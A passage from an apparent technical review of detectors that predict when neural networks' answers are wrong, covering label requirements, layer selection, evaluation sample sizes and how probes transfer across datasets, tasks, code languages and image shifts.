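Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, so simply counting them is misleading. A common alternative is the participation ratio. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the observed pattern of variances. If the variances along the principal components are v₁, v₂ and so on, the participation ratio is

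P = (Σᵢ vᵢ)² / Σᵢ vᵢ²

For example, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 6²/18 = 2, so these three directions count as two.

A higher participation ratio can make a direction easier to learn when the total variance is fixed. Adding dimensions had the opposite effect in the calculation above because each one also added variance. When the variances differ, the sum of their squares replaces d in the formula for s. A total variance of 50 contributes 2,500 to this sum if it lies along one direction, 50 if it is spread evenly over 50 directions, and 12.5 if it is spread evenly over 200. With D = 2 and 80 labels per group, spreading it over 200 directions instead of 50 raises the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.99, partly because each group becomes narrower along the line between the centres.

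The theory described by Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky includes the same effect. For two categories of equal size, the error rate is the area of the normal distribution beyond

SNR = ½g² / √(1/(Pm) + o₁/m + o₂)

where g is the distance between the centres relative to the size of a category, and m is the number of examples of each. The terms o₁ and o₂ measure how far each category varies along the line between the centres. The formula closely matched the errors measured with one, two and five examples. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, likewise found that few-example accuracy rose with the number of effective dimensions across most layers of artificial networks.

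More labels reduce the first two terms under the root but not o₂. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) also distinguishes errors that shrink with more examples from errors that remain. More labels therefore give a detector a better estimate of a direction, but they cannot separate right and wrong answers that overlap along it.

Measurements suggest that hidden features occupy far fewer dimensions than they have entries. The intrinsic dimension of a set of features is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where they lie. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated this number for six language models. The estimate peaked at about 19 to 22 in every model, although the feature vectors had between 768 and 2,048 entries.

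These figures cannot simply replace d in the calculation, because the surface may be curved. A coiled wire is one-dimensional, but it extends in three directions, and a linear probe's errors depend on those directions. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) counted straight directions across 58 language models and found more of them in middle layers. Probes often work best in these layers, which is further evidence that high dimension alone is not a problem.

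Wider models may not need more labels. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the participation ratio of the directions that distinguish groups of prompts did not rise with model width. This result doesn't concern correctness, but *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that its difference-of-means probe needed fewer examples with larger models.

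### Evidence from true and false text

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested how many directions it takes to separate true text from false. They gave three language models prepared examples of both, from three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples each, and recorded the features at the last token. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

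| Features used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means only | 0.834 |
| Two directions chosen using labels | 0.910 |
| Five directions chosen using labels | 0.941 |
| 100 directions of greatest variance | 0.929 |
| All features | 0.952 |
| All features, with the difference of means removed | 0.499 |

Lee, Seo and Lim emphasise the last row, where removing a single direction reduced detection to chance. This is bound to happen with a linear classifier, because removing the difference of means leaves the two groups with the same average in the training data, and the best-fitting logistic regression then gives every feature a weight of zero. The same would happen even if the groups differed in all 4,096 features.

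The rows for two and five directions are better evidence because they come close to the result for all features. A small neural network also did no better than logistic regression on all features (differences of at most 0.002), so a straight boundary was enough.

The difference of means accounts for less than 3% of the total variance, so compressing the features without labels can discard it. On one dataset, the five directions of greatest variance gave an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.926 for five directions chosen using labels. Keeping 100 directions avoided most of this loss. Someone with few correctness labels could therefore use plenty of unlabelled text to compress the features, then use the labels to fit a probe to the compressed features.

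A few directions can still involve many neurons. A probe using 200 neurons chosen with labels reached 0.933, but one using 100 neurons chosen at random still reached 0.840. Only 4 of the top 20 neurons were the same when the selection was repeated on five overlapping parts of the data. Fan and Fan's suggestion to select individual features may therefore give unstable results here.

The experiments also support the third premise. With up to 200 labels, a classifier limited to three directions beat logistic regression on all features, but with 500 or more, logistic regression did better. When there are fewer labels than features, an unrestricted linear classifier can usually fit any set of labels perfectly. Regularisation limits this ability by penalising large weights, and it improved logistic regression on all features from 0.928 to 0.952 even with thousands of labels.

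However, a direction learned from prepared text may not detect a model's own mistakes. In a small follow-up with 817 answers written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 370 of them false, such a direction had an AUROC of 0.477, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own errors may also lie along a few directions, but not the ones found in the main experiment.

### Errors are the scarce labels

A model that is 99% accurate makes about 10 errors in 1,000 answers. The next table applies the illustrative formula with D = 2 and d = 50 to different numbers of right and wrong answers.

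| Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.89 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.78 |

When a labelled set contains 10 wrong answers, increasing the number of right answers from 90 to 990 improves performance by only about one point. A balanced set of 160 labels gives better results than an unbalanced set of 1,000. The total number of labels can therefore be misleading unless researchers also report how many of the labelled answers are wrong.

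Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing datasets on which the models' accuracy was neither very high nor very low, so that they had enough correct and incorrect answers. On the dataset about cities, for instance, accuracy ranged from 46% to 80%. A model that is 99% accurate would make only one or two errors in 160 answers, and collecting 80 errors would take about 8,000 labels.

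Balancing the data by discarding right answers does not solve the shortage. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) did this when training probes on made-up citations, keeping one right example for each wrong one. Balancing stops a probe from getting high accuracy by always predicting the more common label. But that strategy doesn't raise AUROC anyway, and in the table, cutting the right answers from 990 to 10 lowers AUROC by about five points. Giving errors more weight during training keeps all the data, although it cannot add information about errors that nobody has found.

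Active selection, in which researchers choose which answers to label, can find more errors with the same number of labels. In the CIFAR-10 example from Galil and colleagues, abstaining on the least confident 20% of images cut the error rate from 5% to 0.5%, so the network must get about 23% of those least confident images wrong. Labelling 200 of them would find about 46 errors, compared with about 10 in a random sample of 200 from all the images.

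However, output confidence already flags these errors, and a detector trained only on them may learn little about confident mistakes, which hidden features would need to catch. It is safer to label mostly low-confidence answers and some high-confidence ones. Answers on which two detectors disagree are also worth labelling, because the labels show which detector is right.

### Labels spent on choices

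Reports of how few labels a detector needs often count only the examples used to fit it. Choosing the layer, the regularisation strength, the weights for combining scores or the threshold may also require labels. The 160-label probe used a layer chosen with 10,000 other labelled questions, and SelfChecker used 10,000 labelled images to select its layers.

Deciding when to stop training can also use labels. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that probes performed well with 128 to 256 training examples. They stopped training based on AUROC on a validation set, which also requires correctness labels. They mention only training and test sets when describing how they split the data, so it is unclear whether the 128 to 256 examples include the validation examples.

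Settings such as regularisation strength can matter as much as the choice of detector. In a comparison by Lee, Seo and Lim on instruction-tuned models, stronger regularisation raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957. They chose the strength by trying several values on the same three datasets.

Choosing the best result from many attempts also makes a detector look better than it is. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained probes at every layer using 400 examples for each model and dataset, split into 280 for training, 40 for validation and 80 for testing. Suppose 32 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.85, and half of the 80 test answers were wrong. If the measurement errors were independent across layers, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.09 above the true value. Neighbouring layers have similar features,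 so the actual bias would be smaller, but not zero.

One solution is to choose the layer in advance. In experiments by Lee, Seo and Lim, always using the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer. When labels are scarce, this loss of about 0.01 may be worth accepting because every label can then be used for training and testing.

Nested cross-validation can choose a layer without setting aside a separate group of labels. It splits the data into several parts and tests on one part at a time. Each time, it splits the remaining parts again to choose the layer, so the test labels never affect the choice. When Lee, Seo and Lim applied a stricter version to their method, which averages probes from five layers, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.010. But they had thousands of examples, and the inner splits become very small when there are only 160.

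Researchers can also use unlabelled features to choose a layer. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) estimate the features' intrinsic dimension at each layer by comparing the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. They then choose the first layer where the dimension peaks, unless it soon climbs steadily to a higher value. They argue that the early peak reflects meaning, while a later one reflects details of wording as the model prepares to produce the next token.

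The table compares this rule with choosing the layer whose probe has the lowest loss on labelled validation data. The figures are average AUROCs over five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets.

| Base model and task | First peak in dimension | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B, questions | 0.853 | 0.846 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 0.608 | 0.591 |
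| Mistral-7B, summaries | 0.771 | 0.712 |

The label-free rule matched or beat the labelled one on average, but it was 3.5 points worse for Llama on TriviaQA. Wang, Cao and colleagues developed the rule after studying how dimension changed across layers on the question-answering datasets, so the results on those datasets may be somewhat favourable. They also used validation labels to decide which version of each probe to keep, so the whole procedure still needs labels even though the rule chooses a layer without them.

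### Labels needed for checking

Testing a detector reliably may take many labels even when training it takes very few. Suppose a test set has 990 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the detector's AUROC is 0.85. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a common approximation, gives a standard error of about 0.08, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.70 to 1.0. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the standard error would be about 0.012.

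Many published test sets are small enough for sampling error to matter. Srey and colleagues (2026) labelled about 1,000 answers for each dataset and kept a fifth for testing, which leaves about 200. If 20 of those are wrong, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.055. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between detectors on a single dataset would then mean little, although comparing them on the same answers removes some of the noise. Averages over several datasets or repeated splits are more reliable.

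A guarantee about accepted answers also requires many labels. If none of 300 randomly chosen accepted answers is wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted answers is still about 1%. A single error would raise this limit to about 1.6%. A base model that is 99% accurate already has a 1% error rate when every answer is accepted, so a 1% limit would not show that the detector helps. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 labelled accepted answers with no errors.

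Active selection can reduce the number of labels needed to estimate AUROC, but the estimate has to account for how the answers were chosen. Suppose researchers label every answer with a low score and one in ten of the others. Each label from the second group should count ten times, because it represents ten answers. Without this correction, low-scoring answers would count too much and the AUROC could be misleading. The weighting also makes the estimate less certain if it depends on a few confident errors, since each of those counts ten times.

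Researchers can make claims about small amounts of data comparable by reporting how many right and wrong answers they used for training, for choosing settings and for testing. A confidence interval for the result would show whether the test set contained enough errors to support the claim.

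## How well detectors carry over to new data and tasks

The label counts in the previous section apply when the answers to be scored resemble the labelled ones. In practice, the data will often differ. The difference may be small, such as blur on a photograph, or large, such as a move from quiz answers to biographies.

A detector can fail on new data because the base model's features no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, or because they separate them along a direction that the detector doesn't use. Researchers can tell which by training another detector on labels from the new data. If it works, the features still separate right answers from wrong ones.

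### Altered images and the choice of layer

A probe usually uses one layer, and the best layer can change with the data. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) studied this on a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. They froze the network and trained a linear probe at each layer to recognise the classes in eleven other image datasets. The less these images resembled the network's training data, the worse the last layers did compared with the middle ones.

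When they fine-tuned the network on each dataset, the last layers again became the best for probing, and they concluded that distribution shift causes the decline. But fine-tuning also trains the last layers to produce the classes that the probe has to recognise, which would favour those layers even without a shift. They also ranked the datasets by the fine-tuned network's accuracy, so a dataset that was difficult but not shifted would count as shifted.

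Some of the same researchers ran a cleaner test in a later study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026). They trained probes on features from 15 vision models, using ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and tested them on corrupted copies. As the corruption became more severe, the best features came from earlier layers, and their advantage over the last layer's output grew.

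Both studies also probed features inside the layers. Each transformer layer contains a small feedforward network that expands the features, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result. Researchers usually probe the layer's output, but can also probe the expanded features. In the 86-million-parameter model, the best probe on expanded features correctly classified 63.4% of images with speckle noise, compared with 59.8% for the best probe on layer outputs. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, probing the expanded features was less accurate, at 85.3% compared with 92.1%.

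Across the 15 models and 18 datasets of the later study, the best single location was most often the expanded features of the last layer. This qualifies the earlier advice to use middle layers. Always reading from there improved accuracy in 64% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, and captured 42% of the gain from choosing the best location each time. Those best locations were chosen using the test labels, so the gain from them is an upper limit on what is achievable in practice.

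Choosing the location tended to help more on harder datasets (rank correlation 0.87). Some of this correlation is unavoidable. One of the models, DINOv2, classified 99.6% of flower photographs correctly from its last layer's output, so no other location could add more than 0.4 percentage points.

These studies measure how well a probe recognises the class of an image, so they are only indirect evidence about failure prediction. A detector like SelfChecker could benefit if a middle layer still indicates the right class on noisy photographs that the network gets wrong. But the middle layer may be wrong on the same images as the output, and then it would add nothing. Shin and Kim's CANARY gave small but reliable improvements on shifted images, but it uses only the last features before the output, so its results don't show whether middle layers help.

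### Robots and missed pedestrians

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested whether a failure monitor fitted to one kind of image alteration works on another. OpenVLA is an open vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. It ran five simulated tasks 20 times each, and its success rate fell from 57% with ordinary images to 17% when a black rectangle covered part of the view.

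Mahato and Ren recorded hidden features at every step of these runs and trained a logistic probe to pick out the steps shortly before a failure. In failed runs with the black rectangle, the probe distinguished the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. Its AUROC fell to 0.689 when they applied it unchanged to runs in which the camera image was shifted sideways or vertically. The AUROC of a difference-of-means monitor fell only from 0.654 to 0.635, so the logistic probe lost most of its advantage over that monitor when the alteration changed.

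The 0.972 is probably too high for new runs. The runs used for fitting and testing had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so some test examples may have been near-copies of training examples. The camera-shift runs also shared these settings. Because the test compares steps within failed runs, a monitor that only tracked how far a run had progressed could do better than chance. Mahato and Ren also changed the image colours, but OpenVLA then succeeded in all 100 runs, so there were no failures to detect.

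The best probe had a high AUROC but still raised frequent alarms, averaging 3.32 separate warnings per run with the threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores on unaltered images. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images failed when no monitor intervened.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, used a second model to help detect errors. Their base model, YOLOv8, draws boxes around objects, and an image counts as a failure if it misses any person. The second model, DINO, learned general visual features without human labels. A trained network called KGFP maps the features of both models to vectors of 64 numbers and scores an image by the cosine of the angle between them:

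score = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

KGFP was trained on about 58,000 COCO photographs to give a high score when YOLOv8 finds every person in the image. Zimmermann and colleagues expected unfamiliar images to score low automatically, because two random vectors in 64 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

The table shows the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each method accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues set each threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs and kept it for the new images. DINO-MLP is a simpler baseline that uses DINO's features.

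| Method | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Handmade objects | Average of six new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 37.0 | 34.2 |
| Nearest neighbours in YOLOv8's features | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 38.5 | 32.8 |
| ViM on YOLOv8's features | 65.5 | 67.3 | 34.1 | 34.5 | 32.4 |
| DINO-MLP | 69.1 | 65.2 | 26.3 | 33.1 | 30.0 |

Without any monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in ordinary photographs. The two distance scores barely improved on that, while KGFP improved on it a lot. KGFP's lead over nearest neighbours shrank from 19 points to 1.4 on the new kinds of image, and KGFP fell behind on sketches and handmade objects. These results don't support Zimmermann and colleagues' claim of large margins on new kinds of image, or their expectation that unfamiliar images would be rejected automatically. The measure also doesn't account for how many images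 each method accepted. A fixed threshold can reject very different shares of new images, and a method that rejects more of them may look better.

### Nineteen features on familiar questions

With language models, researchers can test one detector on many kinds of question. Srey and colleagues (2026), whose probes gave useful scores with 128 to 256 labels, compared 19 features while keeping the rest of the method the same. They used five language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets. The datasets contain factual questions with short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA and ARC). Unless stated otherwise, a linear probe turned each feature into a score.

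The features fall into four groups:

- **Raw hidden features** are the vector at the last token of the answer, or an average over tokens and layers.
- **Attention features** describe which earlier tokens the model draws on as it writes. Each layer has many attention heads, which give every earlier token a weight. The lookback ratio compares a head's average weight on the prompt with its average weight on the answer so far. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75.
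- **Output features** come from the token probabilities. One version keeps the ten largest probabilities, averaged over the answer.
- **Compressed features** reduce the hidden layers to a few numbers. Internal variance, the most successful, consists of the output entropy and two measures of how much the features differ from layer to layer.

One of those two measures is the circular variance. It scales each layer's feature vector to length 1, averages the vectors over the layers and subtracts the length of the average from 1. If all the vectors point the same way, the result is 0. For two vectors at right angles, the average has length 0.71 and the circular variance is 0.29. The other measure, the covariance determinant, is larger when the layers' features are more spread out.

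The table gives average AUROCs. The first column covers all five models and the other two cover only Qwen-3-8B, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little. "Same task" means a different dataset with the same form of answer, such as SciQ after training on TriviaQA.

| Feature | Familiar data | New dataset, same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden features, averaged | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
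| Hidden features, last token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten largest output probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Covariance determinant | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |
| Largest output probability | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |

On familiar data, raw hidden features and attention features did best, and more elaborate features rarely improved on them. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved results for some of the weaker features but added little for the strong ones. Internal variance was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the averaged hidden features.

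The prompt also affected how well the probes worked. When Srey and colleagues asked for one sentence of reasoning before each multiple-choice answer, the probes usually did worse than with direct answers, although the models were no less accurate. Longer reasoning recovered some of the loss. On competition mathematics, however, reasoning improved both Gemma-3-12B's accuracy and the probes' AUROC.

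### How the answers were graded

A detector also depends on how its training answers were marked. Srey and colleagues had a person check 100 answers from each of the three factual datasets and compared that person's marks with those of three automatic graders. ROUGE-L counts overlapping words, AlignScore is a trained model that checks whether two texts agree, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite is a language model used as a judge. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the person.

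| Grader | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| AlignScore | 87% | 60% | 95% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98% | 94% | 97% |

On SciQ, labelling answers by word overlap gave the wrong label for nearly half of them. These errors depend on how an answer is worded rather than being random, so they can change what a probe learns.

Probes trained on Gemini's labels had the highest AUROC, but they had an advantage because the test also used Gemini's labels as the correct answers. Gemini's labels matched the person's on at least 94% of answers in every dataset, so this advantage is unlikely to explain the whole difference on SciQ.

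### A new dataset for the same task

Raw features transferred well to new datasets with the same answer format. For Qwen-3-8B, the lookback ratio had an AUROC of 0.821 and the averaged hidden features had 0.797. Internal variance, a compressed feature, had a lower AUROC of 0.760, so the advantage of compressed features appears only with larger changes.

Code allows a more controlled test because researchers can change the programming language while keeping the same problems. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem and then judged each of its programs with a single "Yes" or "No". Running the programs on test cases showed which were correct.

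Campos and colleagues used the same judging step to predict both whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was correct. These can differ, because a model that rejects a faulty program has given a correct verdict on an incorrect program.

They compared output confidence, a logistic probe on the hidden features, and several other scores. One of these, the value probe, reads only six directions of the hidden features, chosen because they control the model's verdict. To find them, Campos and colleagues took the features of two programs, copied part of one vector into the other, and let the model continue from the changed vector:

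h_new = h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

The columns of R are the six directions. If R were only the first axis of a two-dimensional space, copying the coordinate along R from h₂ = (4, 2) into h₁ = (1, 5) would give (4, 5). Training adjusts R until this copying makes the model give the first program the verdict it gave the second. A logistic regression on the six coordinates then gives the score. The hope is that directions the model uses to reach its verdict will remain more useful after a shift than directions that only correlate with the right answer.

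The table gives AUROCs for Python, C++ and Java. "Same" means that training and testing used the same language, and "new" is the average over the six ways to train on one language and test on another. No test problem appeared in training in any language.

| Base model and score | Verdict, same | Verdict, new | Program, same | Program, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
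| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss, output confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the value probe lost 0.03 when the language changed, while the ordinary probe lost 0.09. The value probe beat the best method that didn't use its directions by an average of 0.042 (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.06). Six random directions did much worse, so the small number of directions doesn't explain the gain.

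On gpt-oss, the value probe had no such advantage. At some of the model's layers, copying the six directions changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but those directions predicted errors little better than chance.

Campos and colleagues say output confidence loses almost nothing when the programming language changes. This follows from the design, because only the temperature setting depends on the training language, and both columns average results over the same three test languages. Its AUROC for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts still varied from about 0.61 on Python to 0.69 on Java.

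Probes transferred less well between benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. On BigCodeBench, a probe trained on LiveCodeBench predicted Qwen3-Coder's verdict errors with an AUROC of 0.480. A probe trained on BigCodeBench reached 0.639, so the features contained a signal that the transferred probe missed. When trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, the value probe reached 0.695, but output confidence reached 0.669 without any labels.

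Predictions of program correctness transferred better, but they rarely beat output confidence. For Qwen3-Coder, the transferred probe scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.650 for output confidence. In the other direction, the probe scored 0.697 and output confidence scored 0.815. For gpt-oss, output confidence beat the probe in both directions.

Much of what transferred was information about which problems the model fails on. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, every method's AUROC for predicting program correctness in a new language was between 0.58 and 0.64. The detectors' scores can help decide which problems need testing, but they are much less useful for choosing among several programs for one problem.

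EigenScore, which needs no labels, also performed inconsistently across benchmarks. It measures agreement between sampled programs by how far apart their hidden features lie. Its AUROC for predicting whether Qwen3-Coder would solve a problem was 0.658 on BigCodeBench but only 0.504 on LiveCodeBench. For gpt-oss, it was 0.518 on BigCodeBench and 0.660 on LiveCodeBench.

### A different task

When the question format changed, raw features lost most of their advantage. For Qwen-3-8B, the averaged hidden features fell to 0.640 and the lookback ratio to 0.547, barely better than guessing, while internal variance stayed at 0.746.

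Srey and colleagues conclude that structured and compressed features are generally more robust, but the results for Qwen-3-8B support this mainly for internal variance. The ten largest output probabilities, which they also recommend, scored 0.588 on different tasks, below the averaged hidden features. On Gemma-3-12B, raw features again lost much of their advantage, but the ranking of the other features changed considerably.

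The covariance determinant seems to improve on unfamiliar data, from 0.529 to 0.661, but Srey and colleagues attribute this to unstable probes. Because the determinant is a single number, a linear probe can learn only whether high values indicate right or wrong answers. Probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders, so a probe trained on unfamiliar data can learn the right direction by chance. Internal variance includes the covariance determinant, so the success of internal variance on different tasks needs confirming on more models.

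Larger probes generally transferred worse than linear ones. A likely reason is that the extra parameters fit patterns particular to the training dataset.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had already questioned whether one direction marks errors across all tasks. They trained linear probes on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. They applied the probes to the hidden states at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.85 at these tokens, compared with 0.71 at the last token.

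Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other nine datasets. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but they were usually little higher than the AUROC of a simple output score, the lowest logit among the answer tokens, so they seem to be weak evidence of a shared signal. Probes beat this score most clearly when the datasets required similar skills, either recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Probes also transferred from TriviaQA to mathematics, but not the reverse, and Orgad and colleagues could not explain why.

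Two of their choices make transfer look better than it would be in practice. They used labels from the test dataset to pick the layer and token. They also counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7, but a user without labels from the new task wouldn't know to reverse the score. Because both choices favoured transfer, the weak transfer results are more convincing.

Later work fits this pattern. The difference-of-means probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues worked on several new sets of factual questions but was close to chance on grade-school mathematics. Semantic entropy probes did better than correctness probes on new datasets, so changing the training target may help more than changing the probe. That comparison covered only question answering, so it doesn't show that semantic entropy probes would work on a very different task.

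### Open-ended text

The largest shift that Srey and colleagues tested was from short answers to paragraphs of text. They asked three models to write on 500 subjects, including people, places and films. One language model split the texts into factual claims, and another, GPT-5.4-Mini, marked each claim true or false. This gave roughly 500 to 1,000 claims per domain for each of the three models.

Some probes were trained on about 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets, and others on 256 claims from one set of biographies. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the eight remaining domains, which include a second set of biographies. The combination averages three probes, based respectively on the lookback ratio, internal variance, and the largest token probabilities computed at every layer.

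| Score | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token features, trained on biographies | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Last-token features, trained on short answers | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Internal variance, trained on short answers | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Combination, trained on short answers | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.660 |
| Output entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
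| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

Internal variance transferred much better than raw features for Qwen and Llama, but it did no better than output entropy, which is one of its three components and needs no labels. The other two components, which measure variation between layers, therefore seem to have added nothing on these texts. They must have helped on the short-answer tasks, where, after a change of task, internal variance had an AUROC of 0.746 and entropy alone had 0.421.

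Performance varied widely between domains, which the averages don't show. For Qwen, internal variance had an AUROC of 0.778 on claims about films and 0.593 on claims about events. Some of this variation is noise. Gemma's texts about books, for example, contained only about 29 false claims, and the standard errors for that domain were around 0.05.

This experiment also compared a linear probe with a small neural network, both trained on 128 biography claims from Qwen. The neural network scored higher on other claims from the same set of biographies (0.737 vs. 0.724) but lower on the eight other domains (0.572 vs. 0.608).

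Differences in grading may explain some of the drop from one domain to another. GPT-5.4-Mini graded claims using reference texts for the first set of biographies but not for the other domains. It marked 33% of Qwen's claims as true in the first set and 67% in the second. The prompts for the two sets differed by only one word, yet the AUROC of the probe trained on 256 claims fell from 0.782 to 0.647. The sets also covered different people, so the effect of grading can't be separated from the effect of changing the people.

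A grader, like a detector, has to be checked again on new data. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite agreed with a person on at least 94% of short answers, but it marked every claim in a sample of 104 claims about books as true, so its labels would have been useless for training or testing a detector there.

The probes also worked with features from a model other than the one that wrote the text. When Srey and colleagues took features from the smaller Qwen-3-4B as it processed Qwen-3-8B's claims, the combination's AUROC was 0.694, slightly above the 0.673 from Qwen-3-8B's features. But performance depended on which model processed the text. With Gemma-3-12B, the lookback ratio's AUROC fell to 0.441, worse than guessing.

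### Why the results differ

In all of these experiments, detectors trained on labels performed worse when the data changed enough, and simple scores often matched them. KGFP remained only slightly better than nearest-neighbour distance, and probes on code or open-ended text often did no better than output confidence or entropy. The results differ mainly in which detectors keep an advantage, and some of the comparisons change one factor at a time.

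The choice of feature affects the score even when the answers, the base model and the kind of probe are the same. For Qwen-3-8B on different tasks, internal variance scored 0.746 and the lookback ratio scored 0.547.

How well a probe transfers also depends on what it predicts. On BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder's transferred probe predicted program correctness better than chance (0.656) but not verdict errors (0.480), although both predictions used the same programs and hidden features.

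Transfer also depends on the base model. The value probe was the most robust score for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts but not for gpt-oss's. On open-ended text, a lookback-ratio probe trained on short answers had an average AUROC of 0.622 for Llama and 0.486 for Gemma. The models each wrote their own text, so this difference may come from the kinds of errors they made as well as from the features.

Srey and colleagues found that raw hidden features still beat the largest output probability on different tasks, by 0.640 to 0.571, while Orgad and colleagues found that probes rarely beat the output. These findings seem to conflict, probably because Orgad and colleagues used a stronger output score, taken only from the tokens that contain the answer. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct, restricting the lowest logit to those tokens raised its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75.

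The two studies of vision transformers also differ in their advice on which layer to use. The earlier one examined a single model with fairly limited training, while the later one included models trained on far more images. In the later study, choosing where in the network to look helped less for the models with more training. The newer models may have been trained on the kinds of photographs that were missing from the older model's training data.

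A few hundred labels from the new data can train a better detector than thousands from another task. On Qwen's first set of biographies, a probe on last-token features had an AUROC of 0.782 when trained on 256 claims from that set and 0.549 when trained on about 7,000 short answers. Output entropy, which needs no training, scored 0.669. But for Llama, the probe trained on biographies scored 0.661 and entropy scored 0.756, so even a detector trained on the target task should be compared with an untrained score.

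## Whether a detector reads correctness or a surface cue

A detector with a high AUROC on familiar data may be responding to something tied to error itself, such as a failed attempt to recall a fact. It may instead be responding to a surface cue that happens to go with error in that dataset, such as a question's topic, format, length or difficulty. Both kinds of detector can do equally well until the data changes, so surface cues may be one reason detectors often transfer badly.

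Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 science questions and 20 of 100 history questions. A probe that detects only the topic scores every science answer 1 and every history answer 0. If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, the right answer scores higher in 64% of pairs and ties in another 32%, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. The table shows the same probe on two other datasets.

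| Dataset | Science questions right | History questions right | AUROC of the topic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Second | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Third | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.20 |

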